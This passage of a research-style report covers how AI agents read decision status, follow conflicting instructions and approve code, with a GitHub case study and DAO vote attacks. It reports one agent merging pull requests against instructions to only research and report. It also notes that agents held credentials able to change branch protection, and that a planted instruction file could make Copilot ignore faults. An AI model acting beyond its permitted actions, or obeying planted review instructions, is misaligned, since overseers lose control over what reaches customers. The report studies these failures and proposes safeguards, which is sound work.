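| Judge | No line | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Marked as an unverified note | "In force", plus a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
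| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete register than with no register, and deleting a different random half of the replacements gave a similar drop. When the line read "in force", judges missed 77 errors, and in 75 of those cases they raised no problem at all. The wording "No replacement recorded" was true, but it didn't bring any judge back to the level it reached without the line.

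When warned that the register had gaps, three of the judges regained most of the catches they had lost, but their false alarms returned too. Some correct answers cited an older standard that a newer one had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 such answers when it had no status line, to none when the line read "in force", and to 8 again when the warning was added. It seems to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the register.

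This makes a forgotten status update more harmful than a missing status field. Suppose Dev accepts ADR 9, which replaces ADR 4, but leaves ADR 4 marked "accepted". If neither record had a status, an agent that read both might work out that the later one replaces the earlier one, but the wrong status could prevent that. Dev could run a script that finds every record claiming to supersede another and checks that the older one points back. This would catch half-finished updates, but not decisions that nobody wrote down.

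Shah and colleagues deleted replacements at random, but a real register is more likely to lack the latest changes because no one has entered them yet. Those are the changes an agent most needs. A standards body did decide to replace each of these documents, but the judges had to work out only whether a document was in force, not whether a group had reached a decision.

### How detailed a status needs to be

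*Presentation, Not Mechanism* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from adding more statuses on questions about what currently holds. The 2,907 questions came mostly from the histories of GitHub issues and Wikipedia pages, and concerned values that people had changed over time.

The experiment compared three ways of giving a model a history of old and new values. A flat memory grouped the values together without showing which had replaced which. A simple store marked a value as no longer valid once a newer one replaced it. RevisionLedger, the most detailed, also labelled how statements were related, such as whether a later one superseded, refined or contradicted an earlier one.

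The most revealing questions were about values that had changed and then changed back, such as a setting that went from 30 seconds to 60 and then to 30 again. RevisionLedger answered these correctly about 18 percentage points more often than the flat memory. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version that kept RevisionLedger's layout but had the labelling switched off. It scored about 16 points higher than the flat memory, so the labels added only about 2 points, which could be chance. The simple store scored nearly 9 points higher than the unlabelled version, and so did better than RevisionLedger too.

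These gains are far smaller than the effect of an expiry date in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, probably because their models saw only the old document. RevisionLedger listed the values in time order, so a model could often find the latest without a label. A team that already keeps a short, dated list of decisions may therefore gain less from adding statuses than a team whose agent finds single documents by search.

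Keeping old values improved answers to questions about the past. Jiang and colleagues wrote 979 questions asking which value had applied just before the current one. Accuracy was 24% with a version of the simple store that deleted old values, 60% with one that kept them, and 72% with RevisionLedger. RevisionLedger lost its advantage when the prompts also included the original text. Its accuracy fell to 31%, compared with 55% for the simple store and 61% for the flat memory.

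Finer labels may be worth the effort for matters that are still open. On questions where sources disagreed and the right response was to give no answer, a stricter prompt improved RevisionLedger's results by up to 15 points but barely changed the flat memory's. A "proposed" status might similarly help an agent if it is also told to hold back. But only 88 questions were of this kind, and a human expert agreed only moderately with the model's sorting of questions into types.

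### Two instructions that disagree

An agent may also receive both the old instruction and the new one with nothing to show which applies. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave conflicting instructions to 14 open-weight models (models anyone can download). For example, one instruction might ask for field names written like `userName` and another for `user_name`. They ran most models with extended reasoning both on and off, producing about 1.89 million replies across 26 configurations. The study concerns instructions and doesn't test whether a decision is current.

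When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed one of them. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. If software pastes ADR 4 and ADR 9 into one message in number order, the older decision comes first, so a model may favor it. Laddha and colleagues didn't test records with statuses, but listing the newest decision first or leaving out superseded records would be a simple precaution.

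They also compared putting a company policy in the higher-ranking system message with putting the same labelled text at the start of a user message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations. This may be partly because the models' chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system message. OpenAI trained its two gpt-oss models to rank system messages first, and they followed the policy more often than the Qwen models did.

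This weakens the earlier suggestion that the company could name Marta as the closer in the agent's standing instructions, because some models could still follow a later message from Owen. The Claude and OpenAI agents that Zhu and colleagues tested followed a written rule almost every time, but that rule conflicted with existing code, not with another instruction. Laddha and colleagues didn't test Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

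This study's closest equivalent to a status label was a priority number. Models received up to six instructions, each with a number, and were told to follow the one with the lowest number. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on did best, following the rule in 98.5% of the replies that followed any instruction. When replies that followed no instruction are included, its success rate with just two priority levels was 87%. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of replies to two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, so Marta would rarely learn from the reply that the agent had dropped one of the instructions.

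### Recording what could overturn a decision

Even if a decision's status is correct when an agent reads it, the decision may be wrong by the time the agent acts. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces that a substation will shut down at 19:50. The substation supplies the restaurant's district, but the notice doesn't mention the restaurant.

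Checking the facts more carefully at 13:05 wouldn't have helped. If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, and a time Δ passes between decision and action, the chance that the fact still holds is at most

e^(−λΔ)

Suppose Marta's company chooses its launch date on 3 March, 72 days ahead, and the plan depends on the venue, the printer and the budget. If each one changes independently about once every 720 days, the chance that none of them has changed by 14 May is e^(−0.3), or about 74%.

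Merimi and colleagues propose a decision ledger that stores each choice with its alternatives, the evidence for it, background facts, the time of action and a revision deadline, the last moment at which someone can change it. When the assistant decides, it also writes three to eight watch conditions, which describe events that would upset the plan. Software compares incoming news with these entries and passes on likely matches, and before the deadline the assistant decides whether to keep its choice. ADR 4's note to review the decision above 2,000 emails a day is a watch condition of this kind. For the launch, an entry might look like this:

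```
Launch on 14 May at the Corn Exchange, deposit up to €800

Status: accepted by Marta, 3 March
Depends on: venue open, printing done by 12 May, budget unchanged
Watch for: closure or power cut at the venue, printer insolvent,
  spending freeze
Last day to change: 30 April
```

Merimi and colleagues tested the ledger on invented decisions and news with five models, from the small Ministral 8B to GPT-6.1 Sol. When the models received no news after a decision, they never changed it, so their accuracy of 36% to 50% was the share of decisions that should have stood. When they received decisive news, they switched in 91% to 100% of cases.

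In the hardest test, many of the decisive notices mentioned the chosen option only indirectly, as in the substation example. Adding watch conditions to the search delivered 92% of the decisive notices, along with 20 of the 96 misleading ones. Searching all the background facts delivered every decisive notice but also 89 of the misleading ones. With watch conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the right final choice in 91% of cases, Qwen3-235B in 64% and Ministral 8B in 62%.

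When Merimi and colleagues gave models related news that shouldn't have altered a decision, Claude kept every decision, but two weaker models, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B, kept only 41% and 19%. Both weaker models dropped every plan where the disruption would end before the activity began. In a group, each of these mistakes would wrongly reopen a decision. An agent using a weaker model could easily waste more of the members' time than the ledger saves, unless software first compares the dates.

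The ledger was designed for choices one assistant makes for a user, and the tests didn't involve an owner, a vote or a disagreement. It also treats every item of news as true, so someone who wanted to stop the launch could send a false notice that the venue had closed. Merimi and colleagues recommend checking sources and asking the user to confirm important changes. In Marta's company, the agent should take the notice to her before the deadline and leave the status unchanged.

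## Pull request approvals submitted by agents at a fintech startup

An agent with access to a developer's GitHub account can approve code in that developer's name, just as an agent with access to Marta's Slack account could add her flag emoji. Agents did this in the autumn of 2026 at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. In *Who Approved This?*, Adam Manji (2026), the company's technical lead, traced its approvals through GitHub's records and the transcripts of agents' work. His own agents submitted the approvals that are hardest to interpret.

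Other teams probably have the same problem. Agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* in Tom's Hardware.

### How a change reaches the main branch

A pull request proposes moving changes between branches, which are separate lines of work within a repository. The main branch usually holds the version that a team builds on. Suppose Dev has changed how the ticket website sends refund emails:

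1. Dev opens a pull request. Call its latest saved version revision A.
2. GitHub runs the company's automated tests on revision A. If the company has made a test a required check, nobody can merge until it passes.
3. Ruth reviews the change. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* gives her three choices: Comment, Approve (the changes are ready to merge) or Request changes. If she approves, GitHub records her account, the time and revision A.
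4. Dev corrects a typo, which creates revision B. Ruth's approval still names revision A. If the company has turned on the right setting, GitHub dismisses her approval and she has to approve again.
5. Someone merges the pull request.

GitHub enforces these requirements only on protected branches, meaning branches an administrator has set rules for. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the rules don't apply to administrators unless the company chooses to include them. Authors can't approve their own pull requests.

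An approval is more precise than a flag emoji in Slack because it applies to an exact revision that nobody can edit afterwards. But GitHub still records only the account that approved it.

### Bashi's rule and its agents

Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its customers' data. Under the audit's criteria, a company should authorize, test and approve changes to its software, but two people need not be involved. Bashi chose to meet the criteria by requiring each pull request to its main and release branches to pass a check and get approval from an account other than the author's.

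The engineering team was Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one coordinated the work and ran the merges, and one reviewed the engineers' pull requests. All of them used his GitHub login. The engineers also used agents through their own accounts, and no agent had a separate account.

When an engineer opened a pull request, Manji's reviewing session examined it. In most cases the session then ran a script that confirmed every check had passed on the latest revision and submitted an approval through Manji's account. GitHub recorded that Manji had approved the pull request, which satisfied the rule. Manji intended the process to work this way.

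He studied all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October. For each one, he used GitHub's records to recalculate whether a valid approval and a passing check had come before the merge, and whether both applied to the exact revision merged. He left out 63 routine updates by a bot. He then searched the transcripts on his computer for the commands that agents had used to approve and merge. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the earliest were from 14 September. He also sent the two engineers five questions about how they reviewed code.

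### Seventy-one approvals with an unknown decider

Before 28 September, administrators could merge without approval, and only 103 of 391 merges (26%) had both kinds of evidence. From 3 October, the rule applied to everyone without interruption. Over the next two weeks, all 263 merges into the main branch met it. The table shows whose approval those merges relied on.

| Account that approved | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
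|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's account | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's, through an agent session | An engineer's account, with signs of agent work | 57 |
| Manji's, through an agent session | An engineer's account, with no such signs | 14 |

In 71 merges (27%), the only approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of them, an agent had also helped prepare the change, although GitHub showed one person proposing it and another approving it.

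Manji cautions that nobody can establish who decided each of these 71 approvals, so they shouldn't all be counted as missing human decisions. He had made some decisions himself and had a session pass them on, and had left others to sessions with instructions to look hard for faults. He kept no record of which were which. The transcripts show that a session issued a command but not who made the decision behind it, so the number of changes that no person had decided to accept could be small or large.

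The evidence that agents submitted the approvals is much stronger. Between 28 September and 16 October, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and he found an agent's command for every one. When he checked 15 of these matches by hand, all 15 were right.

The other 192 merges can't serve as a human comparison group, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and agents may have been involved there too. One engineer told him that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post. By that account a person made the decision, but GitHub records such an approval the same way as one that a session submitted for Manji.

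Whether the 71 approvals were improper depends on what the company wanted from its rule. It got a second account and a passing test, but if it wanted a second person's judgement, it can't show that it got one. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached customers. Manji expects an auditor to read the approvals as his own decisions, so he plans to explain the arrangement in the description of the company's systems that the auditor receives.

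### Approvals with a precondition

An approval can also leave out a condition the reviewer set. On 16 October, just after the study's cutoff, one of the engineers approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both pull requests without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to add the fix to one of them.

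GitHub has no option for conditional approval, so Manji recommends that a reviewer with a condition choose "Request changes". On a branch that requires reviews, this blocks the merge until the same reviewer approves, much like a blocking concern in the Rust project. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* notes that on other branches, the request is informational and doesn't block the merge. Even where reviews are required, anyone with write access can dismiss the request if the reviewer is unavailable, unless the company limits who may do so. An agent with write access may therefore be able to dismiss it.

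Requesting changes takes more of the reviewer's time because they have to come back and approve. A second review seems worthwhile for a wrong figure in a credit analysis, but for a misspelt comment it would be quicker to approve and trust the author to correct it.

The agent that merges could also catch some of these cases. Bashi's merge script checked that each pull request was open and approved, which didn't require reading what the reviewer wrote. Before running such a script, an agent could read the text of every approval and look for words such as "once", "provided" or "precondition". If it found a condition, it would hold the merge until the reviewer confirmed that someone had met it. Language models can do this easily, and a false alarm would only mean asking the reviewer one short question.

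### Approvals of an earlier revision

Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on Bashi's protected branches because the pull request had changed after the reviewer approved it. They affected 84 of the 332 pull requests merged in that time (25%). The reasons were:

- In 51 cases, someone had rewritten the branch's history, so the approved revision was no longer part of it.
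- In 29 cases, someone had brought the branch up to date with the main branch.
- In 26 cases, someone had added new work.

Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 pull requests again before they were merged. The other was released to customers during an emergency, and a reviewer approved it five hours later.

Tying approvals to revisions therefore meant that reviewers had to re-approve pull requests fairly often, though each repeat took little time. One engineer described re-approving after an update that left the changes the same as "close to zero effort", but thought it added little. A reviewer who confirms several identical versions in a row may approve one that contains new work without checking it. An agent could reduce this risk by comparing the new revision with the approved one and listing any lines that differ. The same engineer already left that comparison to agents and automated tests.

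GitHub didn't dismiss any approvals on unprotected branches. On 14 October, one of Manji's agents was finishing a redesign made up of eight pull requests, each building on the branch of the one below. An engineer had approved all eight. The agent merged the top seven in 58 seconds, working from the top down. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the seven were merged with approvals for an earlier revision. Tests on the six merged revisions started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

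The agent didn't break any rules, because Bashi's rule didn't cover merges between working branches. When the combined change of 1,325 lines was ready for the main branch, GitHub dismissed the old approval, the engineer approved the new revision, and the required check passed before the merge. But GitHub's history still shows six outdated approvals on the other pull requests, and it attributes all seven merges to Manji. Software that counts approvals from an export should compare the revision each approval was for with the revision that was merged.

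On 1 October, Bashi's merge script similarly misread a required check. It read a summary of each pull request's status instead of the check's result, and recorded four merges as having passed when the check had failed on three and hadn't started on the fourth. The script now looks up the required check by name on the latest revision.

### How far one company's records can be trusted

Manji studied his own company, directed the agents and chose which incidents to report. He also manages both engineers who answered his questions, so they may have held back criticism. He has an interest in persuading clients and an auditor that the company controls its software well, although many of the findings are unflattering to him. Claude helped him analyse the data and draft the paper.

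His judgement affects the counts less than it affects the choice of incidents. The counts come from records that GitHub kept for other purposes, and he describes the calculation in enough detail for another company to repeat it on its own repository. He plans to release the scripts, but he can't release the transcripts because of client confidentiality, so outsiders won't be able to confirm the link between each approval and a session.

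The 27% figure comes from a team of three over two weeks, and one person ran most of the agents. The share could range from zero at a company where every engineer approves in a web browser to nearly 100% at one that gives every engineer's login to an agent. Agents' approvals would be equally hard to tell apart from people's at any company. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, warns its customers that GitHub can't distinguish an agent using a person's account from that person.

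### GitHub's rules for its own agents

GitHub can apply special rules to Copilot because Copilot acts under its own name. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if someone asks Copilot to write a change, that person's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. The rule treats the person who requested the work as a co-author, which makes sense because otherwise one person could have an agent write the code and then give the only approval.

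People can also start Copilot from a group conversation in Microsoft Teams, where anyone present can help direct it. For pull requests that begin this way, GitHub (2026) lets administrators require one more approval than the repository normally does.

Since September, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approvals count towards the required number of approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval when someone adds commits. A July copy of GitHub's instructions for approving pull requests says that Copilot's reviews don't count.

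In every review, Copilot now also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve. A favourable assessment doesn't count as an approval. An agent that summarises a pull request for Marta should therefore distinguish between Copilot assessing the change as ready, Copilot approving it, and that approval counting in this repository.

GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can review pull requests opened by bots, including GitHub's own coding agent. If the startup lets Copilot's approvals count on these too, a change could satisfy a one-approval rule without a person reading it.

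Another weakness of Copilot's approval as a closure marker is that Copilot takes its reviewing instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. GitHub explains that this lets a team test new instructions before merging them. But an author or an agent could also submit a pull request that contains both a fault and an instruction telling Copilot to ignore that kind of fault. A company that turns on Copilot's approvals should probably exclude the instruction files from what Copilot may approve, so that a person has to look at any change to them.

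Copilot also misses many issues. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports GitHub's estimates that Copilot's three levels of review catch 57%, 61% and 67% of issues. People miss issues too, and these figures don't include a human comparison. A team might reasonably accept Copilot's approval for corrections to its help pages but require a person's approval for anything that handles payments. Either way, the record would correctly show who approved each change.

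None of these rules would have prevented the 71 approvals at Bashi. Its agents were Claude Code sessions using Manji's login, so GitHub attributed everything they did to him.

### Keeping the power to approve with people

Manji recommends giving each kind of agent its own identity and letting only people hold credentials that can approve pull requests. On GitHub, the company also needs a rule about whose approvals count, because an account that is allowed to open pull requests can also submit reviews.

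A code-owners file can provide that rule. It lists the people or teams responsible for each part of a repository, and the company can require an owner's approval for any change to that part. Marta's company might use this one:

```
*             @dev @ruth
/decisions/   @marta @dev
/.github/     @marta @ruth
```

Either Dev or Ruth has to approve changes to most files. The last line that matches a file takes precedence, so only Marta or Dev can approve a change in the folder of architecture decision records. An agent with its own account could draft ADR 9 and propose changing its status to "accepted", but the change would reach the main branch only after Marta or Dev approved it. Each line names two people because nobody can approve their own pull request.

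The last line covers the `.github` folder, where the company keeps the code-owners file. GitHub's *About code owners* recommends covering this file, since otherwise someone could add an agent to the list with an approval from any of the usual reviewers. GitHub skips any line that contains a mistake, so if Dev mistyped the line for the decisions folder, the general rule would apply there and Ruth's approval would be enough.

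The file works only if agents can't use the owners' accounts, so the startup has to take the login away from them first. Manji would surely have been on Bashi's list, so all 71 approvals would have counted as approvals by an owner. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* suggests an automated check that requires at least one approval from a human user, but those approvals would have passed that check too.

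Telling agents not to use a power they hold is a weaker safeguard. On 19 August, one of Manji's agents merged two pull requests although its instructions were to do research, report back and take no action. He later wrote 45 standing corrections for his agents. A technical restriction fully enforced only 3 of them, and 35 were only text for a later session to read. The agents' credentials also let them change the branch protection settings, which Manji thinks only people should control.

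GitHub can also require approval from someone other than the person who pushed the latest changes. On some of the 71 merges, Manji's account had both made the last push, usually a routine update, and given the approval. He hasn't tested whether GitHub would have rejected those approvals.

He proposes recording which session submitted each action and whose decision it was carrying out. A note in the review saying "Manji decided this" is weak evidence if the agent wrote it, since it could have done so without asking him. The decision needs to come through a channel that the agent can't use. The simplest way to do this is for the person to click Approve from an account that no agent can access.

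That would take some of Manji's time. The 71 approvals came to about five a day. If he spent three minutes on each, reading the agent's review and deciding whether to accept it, he would have needed about three and a half hours over the two weeks. Reading the code closely, at 20 minutes each, would have taken almost 24 hours. These times are invented, but they suggest that a team can easily find time for a human to decide on every change, and may not have time for a human to review every change in full.

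### Saying what an approval asserts

The company should therefore state which of these an approval means. GitHub defines an approval as meaning that the changes are ready to merge, but doesn't specify how the reviewer checked them. Manji asked the engineers how far they agreed with the statement "I've read and understood every changed line". One answered 3 out of 5 and the other 4. An auditor who assumed that each approval meant a complete reading would have been wrong about at least one approval.

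Manji concludes from the first engineer's account that an approval at Bashi means that a person validated the agents' findings and accepted the change. The engineers can make this claim honestly, though it is weaker than saying they read the whole change. A person who starts from an agent's findings may never notice what the agent missed.

Both engineers thought their reviews had mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code. In one case, a test that had passed in the automated run failed three of the five times an engineer ran it on their own computer. Someone fixed the fault before the merge. Marta's company could include this kind of testing in its definition of approval: "An approval means that a person has read the agent's review, tried at least one of its claims against real data, and accepts the change." The same document could say that agents may approve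 changes to low-risk files under their own names.

These remedies remain largely untested at Bashi. On 19 October, three days after the study's cutoff, agents were still using Manji's account and the rule about the last push was still off. He intended to give agents their own identity, and to require approval from a human code owner, before the auditor tests the company's controls.

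## The 2022 Beanstalk vote won with borrowed tokens

Some blockchain projects let software count a vote and immediately carry out the winning proposal, with no person in between. In April 2022, someone used borrowed money to win such a vote at Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, and drained its funds. AI played no part in the attack, but Beanstalk's software treated a formal vote as sufficient permission to act, as a careless AI agent might.

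### Votes that run code

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. Beanstalk used Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs called smart contracts, which can hold and move money. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that controls such programs by voting. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, explains why most DAOs count tokens instead of people. A blockchain shows only account addresses, and one person can open any number of them. But the tokens trade freely, so anyone with enough money can buy votes.

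A DAO's proposal can contain code as well as a description. If the proposal passes, the smart contract runs the code, so nobody has to write up the outcome for an agent to interpret. But voters have to read the code or trust that it matches the description.

Beanstalk issued a coin called Bean that was meant to trade at $1. People who deposited Beans or certain other assets received Stalk, which gave them votes in proportion to their holdings. Anyone with at least 0.1% of all Stalk could make a proposal. Halborn, a security company, describes an emergency route that let a proposal skip the standard process and take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it.

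The attacker needed that majority only for a moment, and got it with a flash loan, which works like this:

1. A program borrows money without offering any security.
2. It does something with the money.
3. It repays the loan, with a fee.

All three steps happen in one transaction. If the program can't repay the loan, Ethereum undoes the whole transaction, so the lender doesn't need collateral. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) described how someone could use a flash loan to take over another DAO, two years before the attack on Beanstalk. The lending service Aave was then charging 0.09%, or $900,000 on a $1 billion loan.

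### A day's wait and a single transaction

Beanstalk's founders described the attack at an online meeting the day it happened. A couple of days earlier, an unknown address had deposited about 212,000 Beans, which gave it enough Stalk to make proposals. On 16 April it submitted proposals 18 and 19, which seemed to send 250,000 Beans to Ukraine.

The team had known about every earlier proposal in advance, so these two looked odd. One had code that people could check on a public website, and it did make the donation. The other seemed to be a duplicate. The meeting's notes include the comment "Frankly, we didn't think much of it."

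A little over 24 hours later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, exchanged it for assets that earned Stalk and deposited them. This gave the attacker 67% of the votes. In the same transaction, the attacker used the emergency route to run the proposal's code, which withdrew everything Beanstalk held, and then repaid the loan. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the development team's statement, gives the time of the attack as about 12:24 UTC on 17 April.

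The project lost far more than the attacker gained. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that PeckShield, a blockchain analytics company, estimated the loss at $182 million and the attacker's gain at $80 million. Feichtinger and colleagues put the gain at about $76 million, and Beanstalk Farms counted about $77 million in stolen assets other than Beans. Much of the difference seems to come from the Beans, which were worth 6.5 cents each two days later.

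### Who counted as a member

The software read the result correctly. Stephens points out in *Flash loan governance vulnerability* that the proposal had its two-thirds majority and the contract executed it exactly as written. The fault was in the rule about who could set the closure marker. It let anyone who held two-thirds of the Stalk at the instant of counting close the vote, even if they had held it for less than a minute and would give it up before the transaction ended. The project's leaders, quoted by The Paypers, wrote that Beanstalk had no "flash loan resistant" way to measure support.

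The 24-hour wait didn't help because it came before the decisive votes existed. Anyone checking the count on 16 April would presumably have seen a strange proposal with very little support, and the money was gone by the time it had enough.

The founders probably could have stopped it during those 24 hours. After the attack, they used their control of the contract to pause Beanstalk and shut off voting, and nothing in their account suggests they lacked this power a day earlier. They had no reason to use it because they believed the voting system was secure.

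A rule like this can also become less safe without anyone changing it. Deposits in Beanstalk's trading pools grew sharply in the week before the attack, and the founders said this made it possible to acquire 67% of the Stalk. An outside firm, Omniscia, had audited part of the code, but it and the founders disagreed about whether the audit covered the flaw. Omniscia said the flaw was introduced after its audit, while the founders said the emergency function had been there from the start.

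### Three defences and their costs

The most direct defence against flash loans is to fix everyone's voting power at an earlier moment. If Beanstalk had counted only Stalk held when the proposal appeared, the borrowed billion would have given the attacker no votes. Even a delay of one block (about 12 seconds on Ethereum today) between proposal and count defeats a flash loan, because the borrower has to repay before the block ends. But Feichtinger and colleagues warn that such a short delay leaves honest members no time to organise. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 DAOs in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* and found that 11 waited one to seven days before voting began, while eight had no real delay. The drawbacks of waiting are that every vote starts later and people who join after the cut-off have no say.

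An earlier cut-off doesn't stop someone who buys the tokens in advance. In November 2023, an attacker bought tokens in Indexed Finance, a declining investment project, proposed taking control of its funds, voted, and then sold the tokens, all within ten hours. Other members narrowly voted the proposal down. Feichtinger and colleagues note that once the attacker had sold, anyone could have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did.

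A second defence is a delay between the vote and the execution. It gives people time to notice a bad result, much as Rust's ten-day comment period gives outsiders a last chance to object. It also holds up good decisions, including urgent repairs, which is why a project might want an emergency route. The delay only helps if somebody can still stop the proposal. At Indexed Finance, a second attacker with more tokens arrived six days after the first, and the only defence left was an earlier proposal by the members to lock the funds away from everyone forever. The team eventually paid the attacker about $10,000 to withdraw.

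The third defence is to let named people veto a proposal. They can respond to tricks that the rule writers didn't foresee. But they can also block decisions they merely dislike, and an attacker may try to join or bribe them. Pahari and colleagues conclude that vetoes make DAOs more secure but undermine the decentralized control that DAOs are meant to have.

### Beanstalk's rules after the relaunch

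Beanstalk stayed paused until August 2022 and came back with all three defences, though its delay was short. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022) sets out the new process:

- Members vote on a separate website, using the Stalk they held when the proposal was made.
- Nine people hold keys to the contract, and any five of them can carry out a decision. They have to check that the code does what the description says.
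- They must follow the vote unless a flash loan or another attack on the voting has distorted it.
- In an emergency, they can pause Beanstalk without a vote.

A two-thirds majority could still pass a proposal after 24 hours, but a person now had to act on it. Like closers on Wikipedia, the keyholders decide whether the votes show real support, at least when they suspect an attack.

This gave a few people a lot of power. The founders chose the keyholders, who were anonymous even to one another, and only the keyholders could put a proposal to a vote. To limit the risk, the rules let the founders hold at most one key and the development team at most four. Keyholders who acted against a vote would lose their place.

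Beanstalk Farms' *The Path Forward* (2022) said the arrangement would last only until the team had a secure and well-audited replacement. In Beanstalk's later documentation, the keyholders still carry out decisions, and future proposals are expected to remove governance altogether. At a weekly Beanstalk meeting, members argued about whether a coin controlled by keyholders could be the most decentralized of its kind, and one member asked what was wrong with the keyholders.

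### A treasury taken after a week in the open

Attackers don't need a flash loan if buying the votes is cheap enough. Let T be the value they can take, V the price of the tokens they buy, d the share of that price they lose before reselling, and f their fees. The attack pays when

T > dV + f

With a flash loan, d is close to zero. In July 2026, an attack on BonkDAO, which managed funds for the cryptocurrency BONK, was profitable even without one. On 30 June, someone had submitted a proposal for a new governance model. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* reports that the proposal listed only two actions: adding some metadata and sending 4.4 trillion BONK to an address. One account bought and borrowed enough tokens to reach the quorum by itself, and voted on the last day. Only six others voted, and the proposal passed with 99.9% in favour.

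BTC-ECHO's *Angreifer raubt BonkDAO mit einem einzigen Vote aus* reports that more than 18,000 BonkDAO members didn't vote, and that the software then automatically transferred tokens worth $21.2 million. BTC-ECHO estimates that the attacker spent about $4 million on votes, but Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm cited by Protos, traced $8 million. Even if $8 million of tokens had become worthless, the attacker would have gained about $13 million at that day's prices.

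Counting only the tokens each account held when the proposal appeared might have helped, since the account seems to have acquired at least some of its tokens during the week of voting. Extra time after a late quorum might have helped too. Three of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied add two days in that case. But people had already had a week to notice the proposal. Feichtinger and colleagues found that holders voted with an average of only 5% of all tokens across the DAOs they analysed, so a proposal could go unnoticed in many other groups too.

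The next month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reported that it had found a suspicious proposal aimed at another DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million. Fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect, according to *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026). The delay helped in that case because an outside company happened to be watching.

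Less dramatic token purchases are harder to classify as attacks. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) mentions a preliminary study that found some voters held tokens only for the duration of one proposal. Some may have wanted to influence a decision they cared about, which the rules allow. One cryptocurrency adviser asked whether the BonkDAO vote was "just a functioning DAO."

### AI agents as voters

There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI agent capturing a token vote, and few projects advertise agents that vote. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 projects that combine AI with blockchains. Of the 750 with a usable description, only ten described agents taking part in governance, and those agents may never have voted.

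Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent read each proposal and its discussion, then chose an option. Its choices closely matched the real outcomes, but it also received data on how the voting had developed and on market prices up to three days after the vote. A live voter wouldn't have all of this, so the match is weak evidence of how well the agent judges proposals. An agent that closely follows the majority also wouldn't protect a DAO from an attacker who has bought a majority of the votes.

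Agents could be more useful for reading proposals. BonkDAO's proposal openly listed a transfer of 4.4 trillion tokens, and an agent that compared each proposal's actions with its description could have warned members on the first day. Beanstalk's second proposal would have been harder to assess, but an agent could at least have told the team that nobody had checked the proposal's code.

### A team whose members are known

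Most workplace teams can avoid the problem of borrowed votes by counting people instead of tokens. Marta's company has a list of its five members, so nobody can briefly borrow extra votes, and anyone who cheated could be identified and lose their job. The company therefore doesn't need nine keyholders to approve a launch date.

The same danger exists if membership is easy to change during a vote. Suppose the bakery cooperative lets its agent order flour as soon as a poll closes with a majority. Four members have voted for the new mill and six against. On the last day, an admin who supports it adds three friends to the group, and their votes pass the proposal by seven to six. The agent should compare the voters with the list of members on the day the poll opened, and ask before acting if the two differ. It also shouldn't count votes from agents' accounts, because one person could use them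 to vote several times, as with duplicate accounts on Wikipedia.

The cooperative could also make its agent wait two days after a vote before paying a new supplier, and send every member the exact order it is about to place. The wait would do little harm when buying flour, but it would be too long when a broken oven needs repair. Beanstalk's emergency route was dangerous partly because it could be used for anything, including paying out all the money. The cooperative could give its own emergency route much less power by letting any two members tell the agent to stop an order or to spend up to €200 on a repair, while larger payments still require the full vote and the wait.
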